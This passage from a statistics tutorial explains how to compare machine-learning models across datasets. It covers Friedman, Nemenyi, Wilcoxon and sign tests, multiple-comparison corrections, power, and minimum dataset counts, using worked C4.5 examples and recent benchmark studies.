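Here R_j is the average rank of model j, and the sum runs over all k models. In the example, the average ranks differ from 2.5 by +0.643, −0.500, +0.393 and −0.536. The squared differences add up to 1.105, and multiplying by 12 × 14/20 gives 9.28.

If the models perform equally well and there are enough datasets and models, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. For four models, it would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, Demšar requires more than ten datasets and more than five models for this approximation, and points to tables of exact values for smaller studies.

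In 1980 Ronald Iman and James Davenport showed that the chi-squared version is conservative, meaning that its actual error rate is below the permitted one. They proposed a corrected statistic:

F_F = (N−1)χ²_F / (N(k−1) − χ²_F)

Researchers compare this statistic with an F distribution, another standard reference curve, with k−1 and (k−1)(N−1) degrees of freedom. For C4.5, the statistic is 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28), or 3.69. This exceeds the critical value of 2.85, so we can reject the hypothesis that all four versions are equally good.

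### The Nemenyi test and the critical difference

Under the Nemenyi test, two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k+1)/(6N))

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two average ranks when all k models are equal. To derive it, start with a single dataset. A rank that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to k has variance (k²−1)/12. The ranks always add up to the same total, so a higher rank for one model means lower ranks for the others, and any two ranks have a covariance of −(k+1)/12. The difference between two ranks therefore has variance

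2 × [(k²−1)/12 + (k+1)/12] = k(k+1)/6.

Averaging over N datasets divides this by N.

The factor q is the number of standard errors that the gap must reach. Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) explain where it comes from in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*. When all the models are equal and N is large, the gaps between average ranks behave like the gaps between k independent draws from a normal distribution. For draws with a standard deviation of 1, tables of the Studentized range list the value that the difference between the largest and smallest draw exceeds with probability α. Dividing this value by √2, the standard deviation of the difference between two draws, gives q. One threshold can cover all the pairs because if the widest gap is too small to be significant, so is every other gap. At α = 0.05, q is 1.960 for two models and 2.569 for four.

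For the C4.5 example, the standard error is √(20/84), or 0.488, and the critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488, or 1.25. The largest gap between average ranks is 1.179, so no pair differs significantly under the Nemenyi test.

| Pair | Gap in average rank | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain and both tuned | 1.179 | 2.42 | 0.016 |
| plain and m tuned | 1.143 | 2.34 | 0.019 |
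| cf tuned and both tuned | 0.929 | 1.90 | 0.057 |
| cf tuned and m tuned | 0.893 | 1.83 | 0.067 |
| plain and cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| m tuned and both tuned | 0.036 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Researchers who apply Holm's procedure to all six pairs find no significant differences, because the smallest p-value, 0.016, is above the first threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. If they had decided beforehand to test only whether tuning improves on plain C4.5, they would have needed three comparisons, with thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The p-values for those comparisons are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.61, so they would have found two significant differences in the same data.

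Researchers could also accept a higher error rate. At α = 0.10 the critical difference falls to 1.12, and plain C4.5 is significantly worse than the version with only m tuned and the version with both m and cf tuned. The version with only cf tuned doesn't differ significantly from any of the other three, so the test doesn't show whether it belongs with plain C4.5 or with the two better versions.

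Another difficulty is that q comes from a large-sample approximation. Eisinga and colleagues worked out exact p-values for the gaps and found that the Nemenyi threshold tends to be too lenient when there are more datasets than models. With more models than datasets it can be too strict. They reanalyzed a comparison of 11 methods on four performance indicators, where the Nemenyi test finds two significant pairs. Exact p-values with Bonferroni's correction give four. (The four indicators are probably not independent, so this example is better evidence about the arithmetic than about the methods.)

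### How can the overall test succeed when every pairwise test fails?

The Friedman statistic combines all the gaps, while the Nemenyi test depends on the widest one. If z is the gap between two models in standard errors, some algebra gives

χ²_F = (2/k) × (the sum of z² over all pairs).

For the C4.5 versions, the squares add up to 18.56, and half of that is 9.28, as before. The widest gap contributes less than a third of the total. Most of the rest comes from three other gaps of moderate size, because the two versions with m tuned do much better than plain C4.5 and the version with only cf tuned. Together, the gaps give fairly good evidence that the four versions are not all equal, but no single pair provides enough evidence on its own.

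Suppose four models evaluated on 14 datasets form two pairs, with the models in each pair tied in average rank. The Iman–Davenport test rejects equality once the pairs are 1.94 standard errors apart, while the Nemenyi test requires 2.57. If two models are instead at the extremes and the other two are tied exactly halfway between them, the Iman–Davenport test requires a gap of 2.75 standard errors between the extremes, and the Nemenyi test still requires 2.57. Researchers who run the Nemenyi test only after a significant Friedman test would miss a gap between those two values that the Nemenyi test alone would have found.

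Demšar found that the overall test detected a difference but the pairwise tests did not in only a few of about a thousand experiments. This can happen more often in small studies. *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* (2026) compares classifiers on a few image datasets, separately for several training set sizes. The Friedman test rejected equality at every size except 100 examples, where the p-value was 0.077, but at most sizes the pairwise tests found no significant difference between any two methods.

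The Friedman and Nemenyi tests can also disagree because tied methods are ranked differently in each. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, compared seven methods that explain a model's predictions in words, using six datasets. The critical difference was 3.68 ranks, and the largest possible difference was 6. For a metric of how well explanations convey cause and effect, they reported a Friedman p-value below 0.001 but no significant difference between any pair of methods. Three of the methods had no score on this metric and tied for last place on every dataset, usually occupying ranks 5, 6 and 7. The published Friedman statistic matches the usual practice of giving each of them the average rank, 6, but the Nemenyi p-values match a rank of 5. With a rank of 6 in both tests, the best method would lead these three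 by 4.25 ranks, and all three differences would be significant.

### Adding models can change the verdict on two others

The gap between the average ranks of models A and B depends partly on how often A beats B and partly on the other models in the table. When A has the better average rank, each other model widens the gap if it beats B more often than it beats A, and narrows it if it beats A more often.

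Suppose A comes first and B comes last among four models on all five datasets, so the gap between their average ranks is 3. If researchers then add models that always lose to both, the gap stays at 3 but the critical difference rises.

| Models (k) | q | Standard error with 5 datasets | Critical difference | Is a gap of 3 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.569 | 0.82 | 2.10 | yes |
| 5 | 2.728 | 1.00 | 2.73 | yes |
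| 6 | 2.850 | 1.18 | 3.37 | no |
| 8 | 3.031 | 1.55 | 4.70 | no |
| 10 | 3.164 | 1.91 | 6.06 | no |

Adding two weak models is enough to reverse the result, although A still beats B on every dataset. Correcting for more comparisons explains very little of this. Going from four models to ten raises q by 23% but more than doubles the standard error, and the uncorrected p-value for A against B rises from about 0.0002 to 0.12. The formula for the standard error assumes that all ten models are equal, in which case the ranks of A and B would vary from 1 to 10, but here they don't vary at all. Eisinga and colleagues note that the formula usually overestimates the variance when the models are not all equal, which reduces the test's power.

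In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) simulated two algorithms on 20 datasets to measure how much power the rank test can lose. They drew the scores from normal distributions whose means were 1.5 standard deviations apart. A sign test on the two alone had 94% power. When three much better algorithms were added, the rank test had 4.6% power for the same pair, even without a correction for the number of pairs. With five algorithms, the standard error of the difference in mean rank is √5 times as large as in the sign test. With Bonferroni's correction for ten pairs, the required difference would be 1.4, but the mean ranks of two algorithms that always take the bottom two places can differ by at most 1.

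Adding models can also create a significant difference between two others. In another of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any sensible test of the pair alone gives a p-value of 1. Three more algorithms are then added, which all score between A and B where B wins but never where A wins. B therefore leads by four ranks on ten datasets and trails by one rank on the other ten. Its average rank is 1.5 better than A's, and the difference is significant. Researchers could produce this effect by accident if they included several slightly weaker variants of their own method, because the variants could fill the ranks between it and a rival it beat, making the win look larger.

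This also happens with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 54 datasets, including naive Bayes and a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes. They compared these two alongside each possible pair of the other five, and the difference between the two was significant with seven of the ten pairs.

The Nemenyi test also gives only weak control over false claims. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, if one model differs from the rest, the test can produce too many false claims among the rest. Suppose models A and B are equally likely to win on any dataset, and model C always scores between them. The difference in rank between A and B on a single dataset is then always +2 or −2, so its variance is 4, while the formula for three models gives 2. With many datasets, the Nemenyi test would find a difference between A and B about 10% of the time rather than 5%.

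### Comparing each pair on its own

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with a test that uses only the scores of those two models, and then correcting the p-values with a procedure such as Holm's. Their usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works like this:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
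3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that each model won.
4. Claim a difference if the smaller of the two sums is low enough.

The largest difference between plain C4.5 and the version with m tuned is on lymphography, where the tuned version wins by 0.063. This difference gets rank 14. The tuned version loses by 0.008 on breast cancer, and that difference gets rank 7. The rank sums are 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the plain one. With 14 datasets, a comparison of a single pair is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller sum is 21 or less.

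The exact p-value for a sum of 12 is 0.0085, compared with 0.019 from the average ranks. It is lower because the tuned version's wins were mostly larger than its losses. Holm's first threshold for six pairs is 0.0083, so the difference narrowly misses significance. This result depends on how researchers treat the two ties. Demšar splits the ranks of tied datasets between the two models. If researchers drop the ties, which is also common, the p-value is 0.0073 and the difference is significant. The next smallest p-value, about 0.013 for plain C4.5 against the version with both tuned, is above its threshold of 0.01 either way.

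Adding more models can't change the Wilcoxon p-value for a given pair, but it can change the significance threshold. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). From published results for 23 time series classifiers on 108 datasets, they took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others, 3,876 in all. Using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure, they found four different patterns of significance among the same four classifiers, depending on which others were added. They argue for dropping the correction and treating the p-value as a description of how far apart two models are, partly because researchers never count all the variants they tried and discarded, so no correction is complete.

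That is a good reason to distrust a corrected result, but an uncorrected one would be even less reliable. This dependence on other models is also less harmful than the Nemenyi test's. Readers can undo a stricter threshold if the paper gives the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-values. Under the Nemenyi test, the other models change the measure of evidence for A against B itself, and readers would need the full table of scores to recalculate it.

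The tests also measure different things. The Nemenyi test compares models by their average rank among all the models, and the sign test compares two models by how often each beats the other. The Wilcoxon test also takes account of whether the wins tend to be larger than the losses. Rajabinasab and colleagues give an artificial example with three methods and 40 datasets. Method A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.50 on half of the datasets, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.95 on the other half, and C is always last. A and B each win 20 times and have the same average rank, 1.5, so neither the Nemenyi test nor the sign test finds a difference between them. A Wilcoxon test on the same scores gives a p-value of about 0.006 in favour of A.

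Most people would probably choose A, but the low Wilcoxon p-value doesn't mean that A wins more often. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, and here they clearly aren't. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest the sign test when symmetry is implausible, despite its lower power. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that a larger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller one on another. If researchers can't defend that, for instance because the datasets use unrelated metrics, they have a reason to prefer the sign test or average ranks.

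When the assumptions are reasonable, Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure are the better default for comparing all pairs, provided there are enough datasets for a Wilcoxon p-value to fall below the corrected threshold. Some large comparisons already use this approach. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets, first with a Friedman test (p < 10⁻²⁷³) and then with pairwise Wilcoxon tests using a variant of Holm's correction. The Friedman result rules out that all 27 methods are equal, which was already implausible, and only the pairwise tests can show which ones differ. Demšar has since moved further from his 2006 advice. He co-authored *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which calls for replacing significance tests with Bayesian analysis.

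## Why do few datasets make the loss of power so much worse?

When data are plentiful, comparing every pair among ten models takes slightly more than twice as much data as comparing two models. With only five datasets, the same comparison is nearly hopeless. The correction requires stronger evidence in both cases, but with few datasets the differences are also harder to measure, the correction raises the t-test's critical value much more, and rank tests may be unable to produce a low enough p-value.

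### Large standard errors

If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models across datasets, the standard error of the average difference over N datasets is σ/√N. This is 0.10σ with 100 datasets and 0.45σ with five.

Suppose for now that researchers know σ exactly, so that the normal curve applies. To be significant, the average difference must then be at least 1.96 standard errors for a single pair, or 3.26 with Bonferroni's correction for ten models. The correction raises the required difference from 0.20σ to 0.33σ with 100 datasets, and from 0.88σ to 1.46σ with five. The required difference grows by the same ratio in both cases, but the increase is more than four times as large with five datasets.

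For plain C4.5 and the version with both settings tuned, σ is about 0.030 and the average gap is 0.022. With 100 datasets, the gap would need to be 0.006 to be significant for a single pair, or 0.010 after correction for ten models, so a gap of 0.022 would be significant either way. With five datasets, the required gaps would be 0.027 and 0.044, so researchers would miss the difference even without a correction.

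A benchmark with thousands of questions can have the same problem if its questions come from a few subjects. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the models in fourth and fifth place on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, which are 6.6 percentage points apart. If every question were an independent draw, 432 questions would give 80% power to detect a gap that large. But the gap varies a lot between subjects, and allowing for this raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. For this pair, the 12,032 questions give about as much power as 380 independent ones would.

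### The t-test's heavy tails

In practice, researchers have to estimate σ from the same few differences. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error. If the differences happen to be unusually close together, the estimated standard error is too small and t is too large. With five normally distributed differences, the estimated standard deviation is less than a third of the true one about 2% of the time, so we would expect this to happen about once among 45 pairs. With twenty datasets, the probability for one pair is below one in a million.

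The t-test allows for this by using a distribution with heavier tails than the normal curve. With five datasets and two equal models, the probability that t lies more than c from zero, in either direction, is approximately 6/c⁴ when c is large. Setting this equal to α/m gives

c ≈ (6m/α)^(1/4).

For 45 pairs this approximation gives 8.6, close to the exact 8.4. Because m is roughly k²/2, the critical value grows roughly with the square root of the number of models. It rises from 8.4 for ten models to 27.7 for a hundred, while under the normal curve it rises only from 3.3 to 4.4. With N datasets, the fourth root becomes the (N−1)th root, so the critical value grows much more slowly when N is larger.

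The next table compares testing a single pair of models with testing all 45 pairs among ten models, at α = 0.05 with Bonferroni's correction. The last two columns show how large the average difference must be to be significant, in estimated standard deviations.

| Datasets (N) | Critical value, one pair | Critical value, 45 pairs | Ratio | Required difference, one pair | Required difference, 45 pairs |
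|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 8.38 | 3.0 | 1.24 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 4.71 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 3.84 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Very many | 1.96 | 3.26 | 1.7 | – | – |

If the gap between two models' AUCs has a standard deviation of 0.030 across datasets, as it does for the two versions of C4.5, the average gap must be about 0.114 to be significant after correction when ten models are compared on five datasets. That is larger than the gap between the two C4.5 versions on any single dataset, which was at most 0.100. With twenty datasets, an average gap of 0.026 would be enough.

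The effect on power is just as steep. Suppose two models truly differ by one standard deviation, which is a large difference, and the differences follow a normal distribution. This is the probability that a t-test with Bonferroni's correction detects it:

| Datasets (N) | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 7% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 80% | 38% | 17% | 7% |
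| 20 | 99% | 88% | 72% | 52% |
| 30 | over 99% | 99% | 96% | 88% |

Increasing the number of models from two to ten lowers power by only a few percentage points when there are thirty datasets, but from 80% to 17% when there are ten datasets.

Researchers can also choose the power first and calculate how many datasets they need. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (2019) gives a rule for this. Researchers choose d, the smallest difference that would matter, measured in standard deviations, and find the smallest N at which t would exceed the corrected critical value with the desired probability if the true difference were d. The calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how t behaves when there is a real difference. For d = 1 and 80% power, the rule gives 10 datasets for one pair, 18 for five models and 23 for ten. The formula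 based on the normal curve would give 8, 14 and 17.

All these figures assume normally distributed differences. Demšar points out that the t-test needs this assumption when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, which is also when tests of normality are too weak to check it. A correction makes the problem worse because the p-value has to be accurate near 0.001 rather than 0.05, and such small probabilities depend more on the exact shape of the distribution.

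### Rank tests have a smallest possible p-value

The Wilcoxon and sign tests that Benavoli and colleagues recommend don't assume a normal distribution, but they have a limit that the t-test doesn't have. If two models are equal, N datasets without ties have 2^N equally likely patterns of wins and losses. The strongest possible evidence is a clean sweep, where one model wins on every dataset. There are two such patterns, one for each model, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

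2/2^N = 2^(1−N).

With five datasets this is 0.0625. Even two models compared on their own can't differ significantly at the 0.05 level. (Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05. That agrees with a normal approximation, which is too lenient here.)

For any pair to pass Bonferroni's threshold, 2^(1−N) must be at or below α/m, which means that

N ≥ 1 + log₂(m/α).

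| Models (k) | Pairs (m) | Threshold (α/m) | Minimum number of datasets | Smallest p-value with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00111 | 11 | 0.00098 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.000263 | 13 | 0.00024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.0000408 | 16 | 0.000031 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0000101 | 18 | 0.0000076 |

With fewer datasets than this, no difference can be significant, even if one model beats all the others on every dataset by a wide margin. Doubling the number of models raises this minimum by only about two datasets, because it roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and each extra dataset halves the smallest possible p-value.

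Having the minimum number of datasets only makes a significant result possible. With ten models and eleven datasets, a model must beat its rival on every dataset for the difference to be significant. A model with a 90% chance of winning on each dataset would win on all eleven only 31% of the time. With twelve datasets, the Wilcoxon test allows one loss, provided it is on the dataset with the smallest difference. The sign test doesn't allow a loss until there are fifteen datasets.

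The choice of software can also raise the minimum number of datasets. Many programs replace the exact Wilcoxon p-value with a normal approximation when N is large. If a program does this with few datasets, the minimum for ten models rises from 11 to 14. Dropping ties has a similar effect, because N is then the number of untied datasets.

### Which procedures avoid the minimum?

Holm's and Shaffer's procedures don't help, because both stop at the first step if the smallest p-value is above α/m. Bergmann and Hommel's procedure has the same limit, because one of the groupings it checks treats all the models as equal. If every p-value is above α/m, the data are compatible with that grouping, so the procedure finds no significant differences.

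Hochberg's procedure sometimes works with fewer datasets than the minimum because it starts from the largest p-value. Suppose ten models are tested on ten datasets, one fewer than the minimum, and seven of them beat the other three on every dataset. That gives 21 pairs with a p-value of 0.00195 each. Even if the other 24 p-values are all too large to pass, the next one is compared with a threshold of 0.05/25, or 0.002, and passes. All 21 differences are then significant under Hochberg's procedure, while none are under Holm's. They would also be significant under Hommel's procedure, which never yields fewer significant differences than Hochberg's.

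These procedures only work when one model clearly beats the other in many pairs. With eight datasets, one model would have to win on all or nearly all of them in at least 40 of the 45 pairs. With five datasets, the procedures can't work, because no p-value can be below 0.0625 and the loosest threshold is 0.05. Their usual guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons of all pairs.

The Nemenyi test avoids the minimum p-value in a less reassuring way. For ten models on three datasets, the critical difference is 7.8 ranks, and a model that always comes first leads one that always comes last by nine ranks. Three wins out of three are therefore enough for a significant difference, even though a sign test on those wins gives a p-value of 0.25. The additional evidence comes from the eight models in between, and it counts only if we assume that all ten perform equally well. As we saw, the Nemenyi test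 can produce too many false positives when that assumption fails.

### Ten programs and 78 pairs

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared how efficiently code from 13 language models runs. Each model wrote solutions in seven programming languages to two sets of problems, 99 from the programming site LeetCode and 10 heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game. The researchers compared the correct solutions by running time, energy use and peak memory, and estimated each model's overall strength from its wins and losses. They then redrew the problems at random 10,000 times to test all 78 pairs of models, using Holm's correction.

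For running time, 42 pairs differed significantly on the 99 LeetCode problems but only 21 on the 10 programs, even though the gaps were larger on the programs. The slowest model's code took 3.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the programs and 1.6 times as long on LeetCode. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of N, since the problems are of different kinds and the models solved fewer of the ten programs. But Rua and colleagues write that ten problems leave their tests "little power".

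Seven languages and ten problems make 70 tasks. When they redrew individual tasks instead of whole problems, the number of significant differences in running time rose from 21 to 33. They kept the lower figure because solutions to the same problem in different languages are correlated. A model that finds a fast algorithm in Java will probably find it in C# too.

Even the 21 differences depend on the choice of test. Holm's first threshold for 78 pairs is 0.00064, but an exact Wilcoxon test on ten problems can't give a p-value below 0.00195. If the researchers had used that test with one difference per problem for each pair, they couldn't have found any significant differences. Redrawing the problems can give smaller p-values, because a model that leads on all ten will also lead in every redrawn set. The result then relies on ten problems to represent very rare outcomes, and ten may be too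 few for that.

Adding more datasets isn't always possible. García and Herrera mention that suitable ones are hard to find in some fields, such as learning from imbalanced data, where some classes are much rarer than others.

### Simulations with different numbers of systems and topics

*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) simulated comparisons of 3, 5 or 10 search engines on 10, 30 or 50 topics. A topic is a search request with known relevant documents, and it takes the place of a dataset here.

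To make the simulation realistic, they started from 129 sets of search results submitted to TREC-8, an evaluation of search systems. For each system and topic, they fitted a curve for the probability that a document at a given position is relevant. They drew new rankings from the same curves to simulate systems that were equal by construction, and altered the curves to simulate systems that differed. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times for each of the 129 sets.

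When all the systems were equal, uncorrected tests produced far too many false positives. Most corrected tests, especially t-tests, produced them less often than the permitted 5%, but came closer to 5% as the number of topics grew. Only a permutation test that shuffles all the systems' scores within each topic matched the expected rate. With ten systems and ten topics, the low rates are partly due to arithmetic, because a Wilcoxon test with Bonferroni's or Holm's correction can't find any difference and so can't produce a false positive.

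When all the systems differed, Otero and colleagues counted a success only if a procedure detected every pairwise difference, which means all 45 with ten systems. This is much harder than detecting one particular difference, so their power figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

Otero and colleagues also used real results from a collection with hundreds of topics, treating the full collection as the truth and testing on small samples from it. The Wilcoxon test had the most power when they combined it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Some of that advantage arises because the procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is a looser goal than limiting the family-wise error rate. They also cite earlier work by Boytsov and colleagues, who found that corrected tests missed many real differences with samples of 50 queries.

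Low power also makes results hard to replicate. Demšar compared the same classifiers on ten datasets drawn at random from a collection of forty, and repeated this a thousand times. He then estimated how often two such experiments would agree on whether a difference is significant. If the power is q, they agree with probability q² + (1−q)², which is only 50% when the power is 50%. He advised using as many suitable datasets as possible. However, agreement can also be high because power is very low. With 17% power, as for ten models on ten datasets in the table above, two experiments would agree 72% of the time, mostly because both would miss the difference.

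### How much of the strictness is wasted?

A correction wastes power if its actual error rate is well below 5%, because a looser threshold would reveal more real differences and still keep the error rate within 5%. Wainer criticizes Bonferroni's correction for this, because it ignores the overlap between comparisons. As we saw, ignoring the overlap loses very little power when there is plenty of data.

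With ten models on ten datasets, no threshold gives the Wilcoxon tests an error rate between zero and 7%. At the corrected threshold, no p-value can pass, so the error rate is zero and the permitted 5% goes unused. Suppose researchers relaxed the threshold just enough to accept clean sweeps, where one model beats another on all ten datasets. If all ten models are equal and every ordering is equally likely, each pair has a 1 in 512 chance of a clean sweep. Adding this up over the 45 pairs gives an error rate of 8.8%, and allowing for the overlap between pairs still leaves at least 7.3%.

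The same is true of every row in the table of minimum numbers. With one dataset fewer, accepting clean sweeps would push the family-wise error rate above 6%. The minimums therefore reflect how little a pattern of wins can establish with so few datasets, not the crudeness of Bonferroni's arithmetic. With five datasets and ten equal models, we would expect about 2.8 clean sweeps by luck (45 pairs, each with a 1/16 chance). So beating a baseline on all five datasets is weak evidence if the baseline is one of many models the researchers compared.

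Wins and losses don't contain all the information, however. The sizes of the differences and the scores of the other models can add some, if researchers are willing to make assumptions about them. *Optimal multiple testing under family-wise error control* (2026) illustrates how much such assumptions can help. In its simulations, the size of real effects stayed the same while the number of hypotheses rose from 3 to 12. The average power of Hommel's procedure fell from 56% to 33%. A procedure designed around the assumed distribution of real effects fell only from 64% to 61%, with an error rate that stayed near 5%. The gap could be wider in a typical comparison, since six models already make fifteen pairs. But with a handful of datasets, researchers rarely know how large the real differences are likely to be, and a procedure built around a wrong guess may lose much of this advantage.

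### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Comparing ten models on five datasets will usually produce no significant differences, whether or not the models are equal. A corrected t-test misses a difference of one standard deviation between two of the models 98% of the time, and it finds no difference between two equal models 99.9% of the time. Because these probabilities are almost the same, a non-significant result is little evidence about whether the two models differ. With 80% power, the test would miss a real difference only 20% of the time, so a non-significant result would be about five times more likely if the models were equal than if they differed.

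Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 3 percentage points on five datasets, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. If this is the only pair compared, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points. Corrected for 45 pairs, it runs from −4.5 to 10.5. The difference is no longer significant, but the interval still includes a ten-point advantage for A, so the result does not show that the models are about equally good. To show that, researchers would need an interval narrow enough to rule out every difference that matters.

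Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference doesn't help, because it only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05, for example, always has an "observed power" of about 50%. Kotawala warns against using this calculation to argue that a ranking is true or false. He instead uses the observed gap to estimate how large a benchmark must be to reliably detect a gap of that size. If the benchmark is smaller than that, he calls the pair of models "unresolved", and he stresses that this doesn't mean they are equal.

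When non-significant differences count as ties, a model can rank higher because it failed more tasks. Rua and colleagues call a model a tied leader if no other model beats it significantly. On the ten programs, GPT-5.4 mini is a tied leader for running time, although its code took 3.6 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the tasks that both solved. GPT-5.4 mini produced correct code for only 24 of the 70 tasks, which left too little data to show a significant difference. If it had solved more tasks with equally slow code, it probably wouldn't have been a tied leader. Rua and colleagues acknowledge that a tied leader isn't necessarily as efficient as GPT-6 Astra.

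Their results for peak memory on the 99 LeetCode problems are better evidence of similarity. No pair differed significantly there either, but each of the 13 models had an estimated 49% to 51% chance of beating another model on a given task. These results support similarity because the estimates are so close to 50% and come from 99 problems. The models' code may still differ more than this suggests, because the software that runs each language may account for most of the memory used.

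## What recovers power while still limiting false claims?

Testing fewer pairs is the easiest way to regain power because it needs no extra data. Researchers who propose a new model often only want to know whether it beats the existing ones. They can test the new model, called the control, against each of the others, which takes k−1 tests for k models. Demšar advises against comparing every pair in this case.

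### Comparing every model with one control

The next table uses Bonferroni's correction at α = 0.05. The minimum number of datasets is for exact Wilcoxon or sign tests. The last two columns show how much data is needed for 80% power, relative to testing a single pair. They assume data are plentiful.

| Models (k) | Tests, all pairs | Tests, one control | Minimum datasets, all pairs | Minimum datasets, one control | Relative data, all pairs | Relative data, one control |
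|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 1.70 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 2.14 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 2.57 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 18 | 12 | 3.52 | 2.38 |

Comparing each model only with a control, rather than with every other model, helps most when there are many models. For a t-test with ten models and five datasets, this lowers the critical value from 8.4 to 5.4, which is still very high. Dunnett's test also accounts for the fact that every comparison shares the control, but when data are plentiful this lowers the critical value only slightly, from 2.77 to 2.69 with ten models.

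In exchange, researchers learn nothing about the other pairs, and they must choose the control before they see the results. For example, *GameEngineBench* (2026) compares eleven configurations of coding agents on 110 tasks in a networked game engine, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate configuration. An exact McNemar test (a sign test on the tasks that only one of the two solved) compares each of the 55 pairs. After Holm's correction, 27 pairs differ significantly.

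Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort solved more tasks than each of its ten rivals, but three of those leads are not significant. The last column below shows what Holm's procedure would have given if Fable 5 had been the control.

| Rival | Solved only by Fable 5 | Solved only by the rival | p-value | Adjusted for 55 pairs | Adjusted for 10 control tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 21 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.070 | 0.007 |
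| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 21 | 7 | 0.013 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 21 | 8 | 0.024 | 0.482 | 0.025 |

All ten leads would then be significant. But this would be valid only if the researchers had named Fable 5 as the control beforehand. Choosing it because it ranked first would leave the other 45 comparisons out of the correction.

Suppose ten models are equally good and their scores are equally noisy. The widest gap between any two of them always involves the top scorer, so testing the top scorer against the other nine produces a false claim whenever testing all 45 pairs at the same threshold would. With plenty of data and a threshold corrected for only nine tests, a false claim occurs about 15% of the time instead of the permitted 5%.

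Using the best performer as the control can bias comparisons, but in the safer direction when the goal is to show an improvement. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares ways of finding web links in papers, using different combinations of file formats. For each metric, it takes the best-performing single format as the control and tests 62 other combinations against it on 200 papers, with Holm's correction. If the control came first partly by luck, the other combinations look worse by comparison, so false claims that a combination beats the control become less likely and false claims that it is worse become more likely.

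Researchers can avoid dividing α if they list their tests in a fixed order beforehand. They test each pair in turn at the full 0.05 level and stop at the first non-significant result. This limits the family-wise error rate because no later pair can produce a false claim unless the first equal pair on the list does. Six datasets are then enough for a rank test to find a difference, however long the list is. However, a non-significant result near the top prevents all later pairs from being tested. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, complains that researchers can use this procedure to avoid any real correction. That worry is fair if they choose the order after looking at the data, but otherwise the guarantee holds.

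### Which tests belong in the set?

A correction depends on which tests researchers count together, and practice varies a lot. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested all pairs of models and applied Bonferroni's correction separately for each combination of benchmark and metric. One such set would contain 120 tests if it included all 16 of their models. With this approach, a paper with many benchmarks can contain many sets, each with its own 5% risk of a false claim.

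*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller sets of tests. It compared five automated systems for reviewing scientific papers with human reviewers, on 200 papers from each of three conferences. Holm's correction was applied separately for each system and metric, so each set contained only three tests, one per conference. Five systems and six metrics make 30 sets. If there were no real differences and the sets were independent, the chance of at least one false claim across the 30 sets could be as high as 79%.

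Phan and colleagues say they want a significant result to reflect consistent performance across conferences, but Holm's procedure doesn't ensure this, because it can yield a significant difference at one conference and none at the other two. When they test whether scores differ between accepted and rejected papers, they group the tests differently, correcting across all metrics for each reviewer. Both groupings are defensible, which makes it hard to choose between them.

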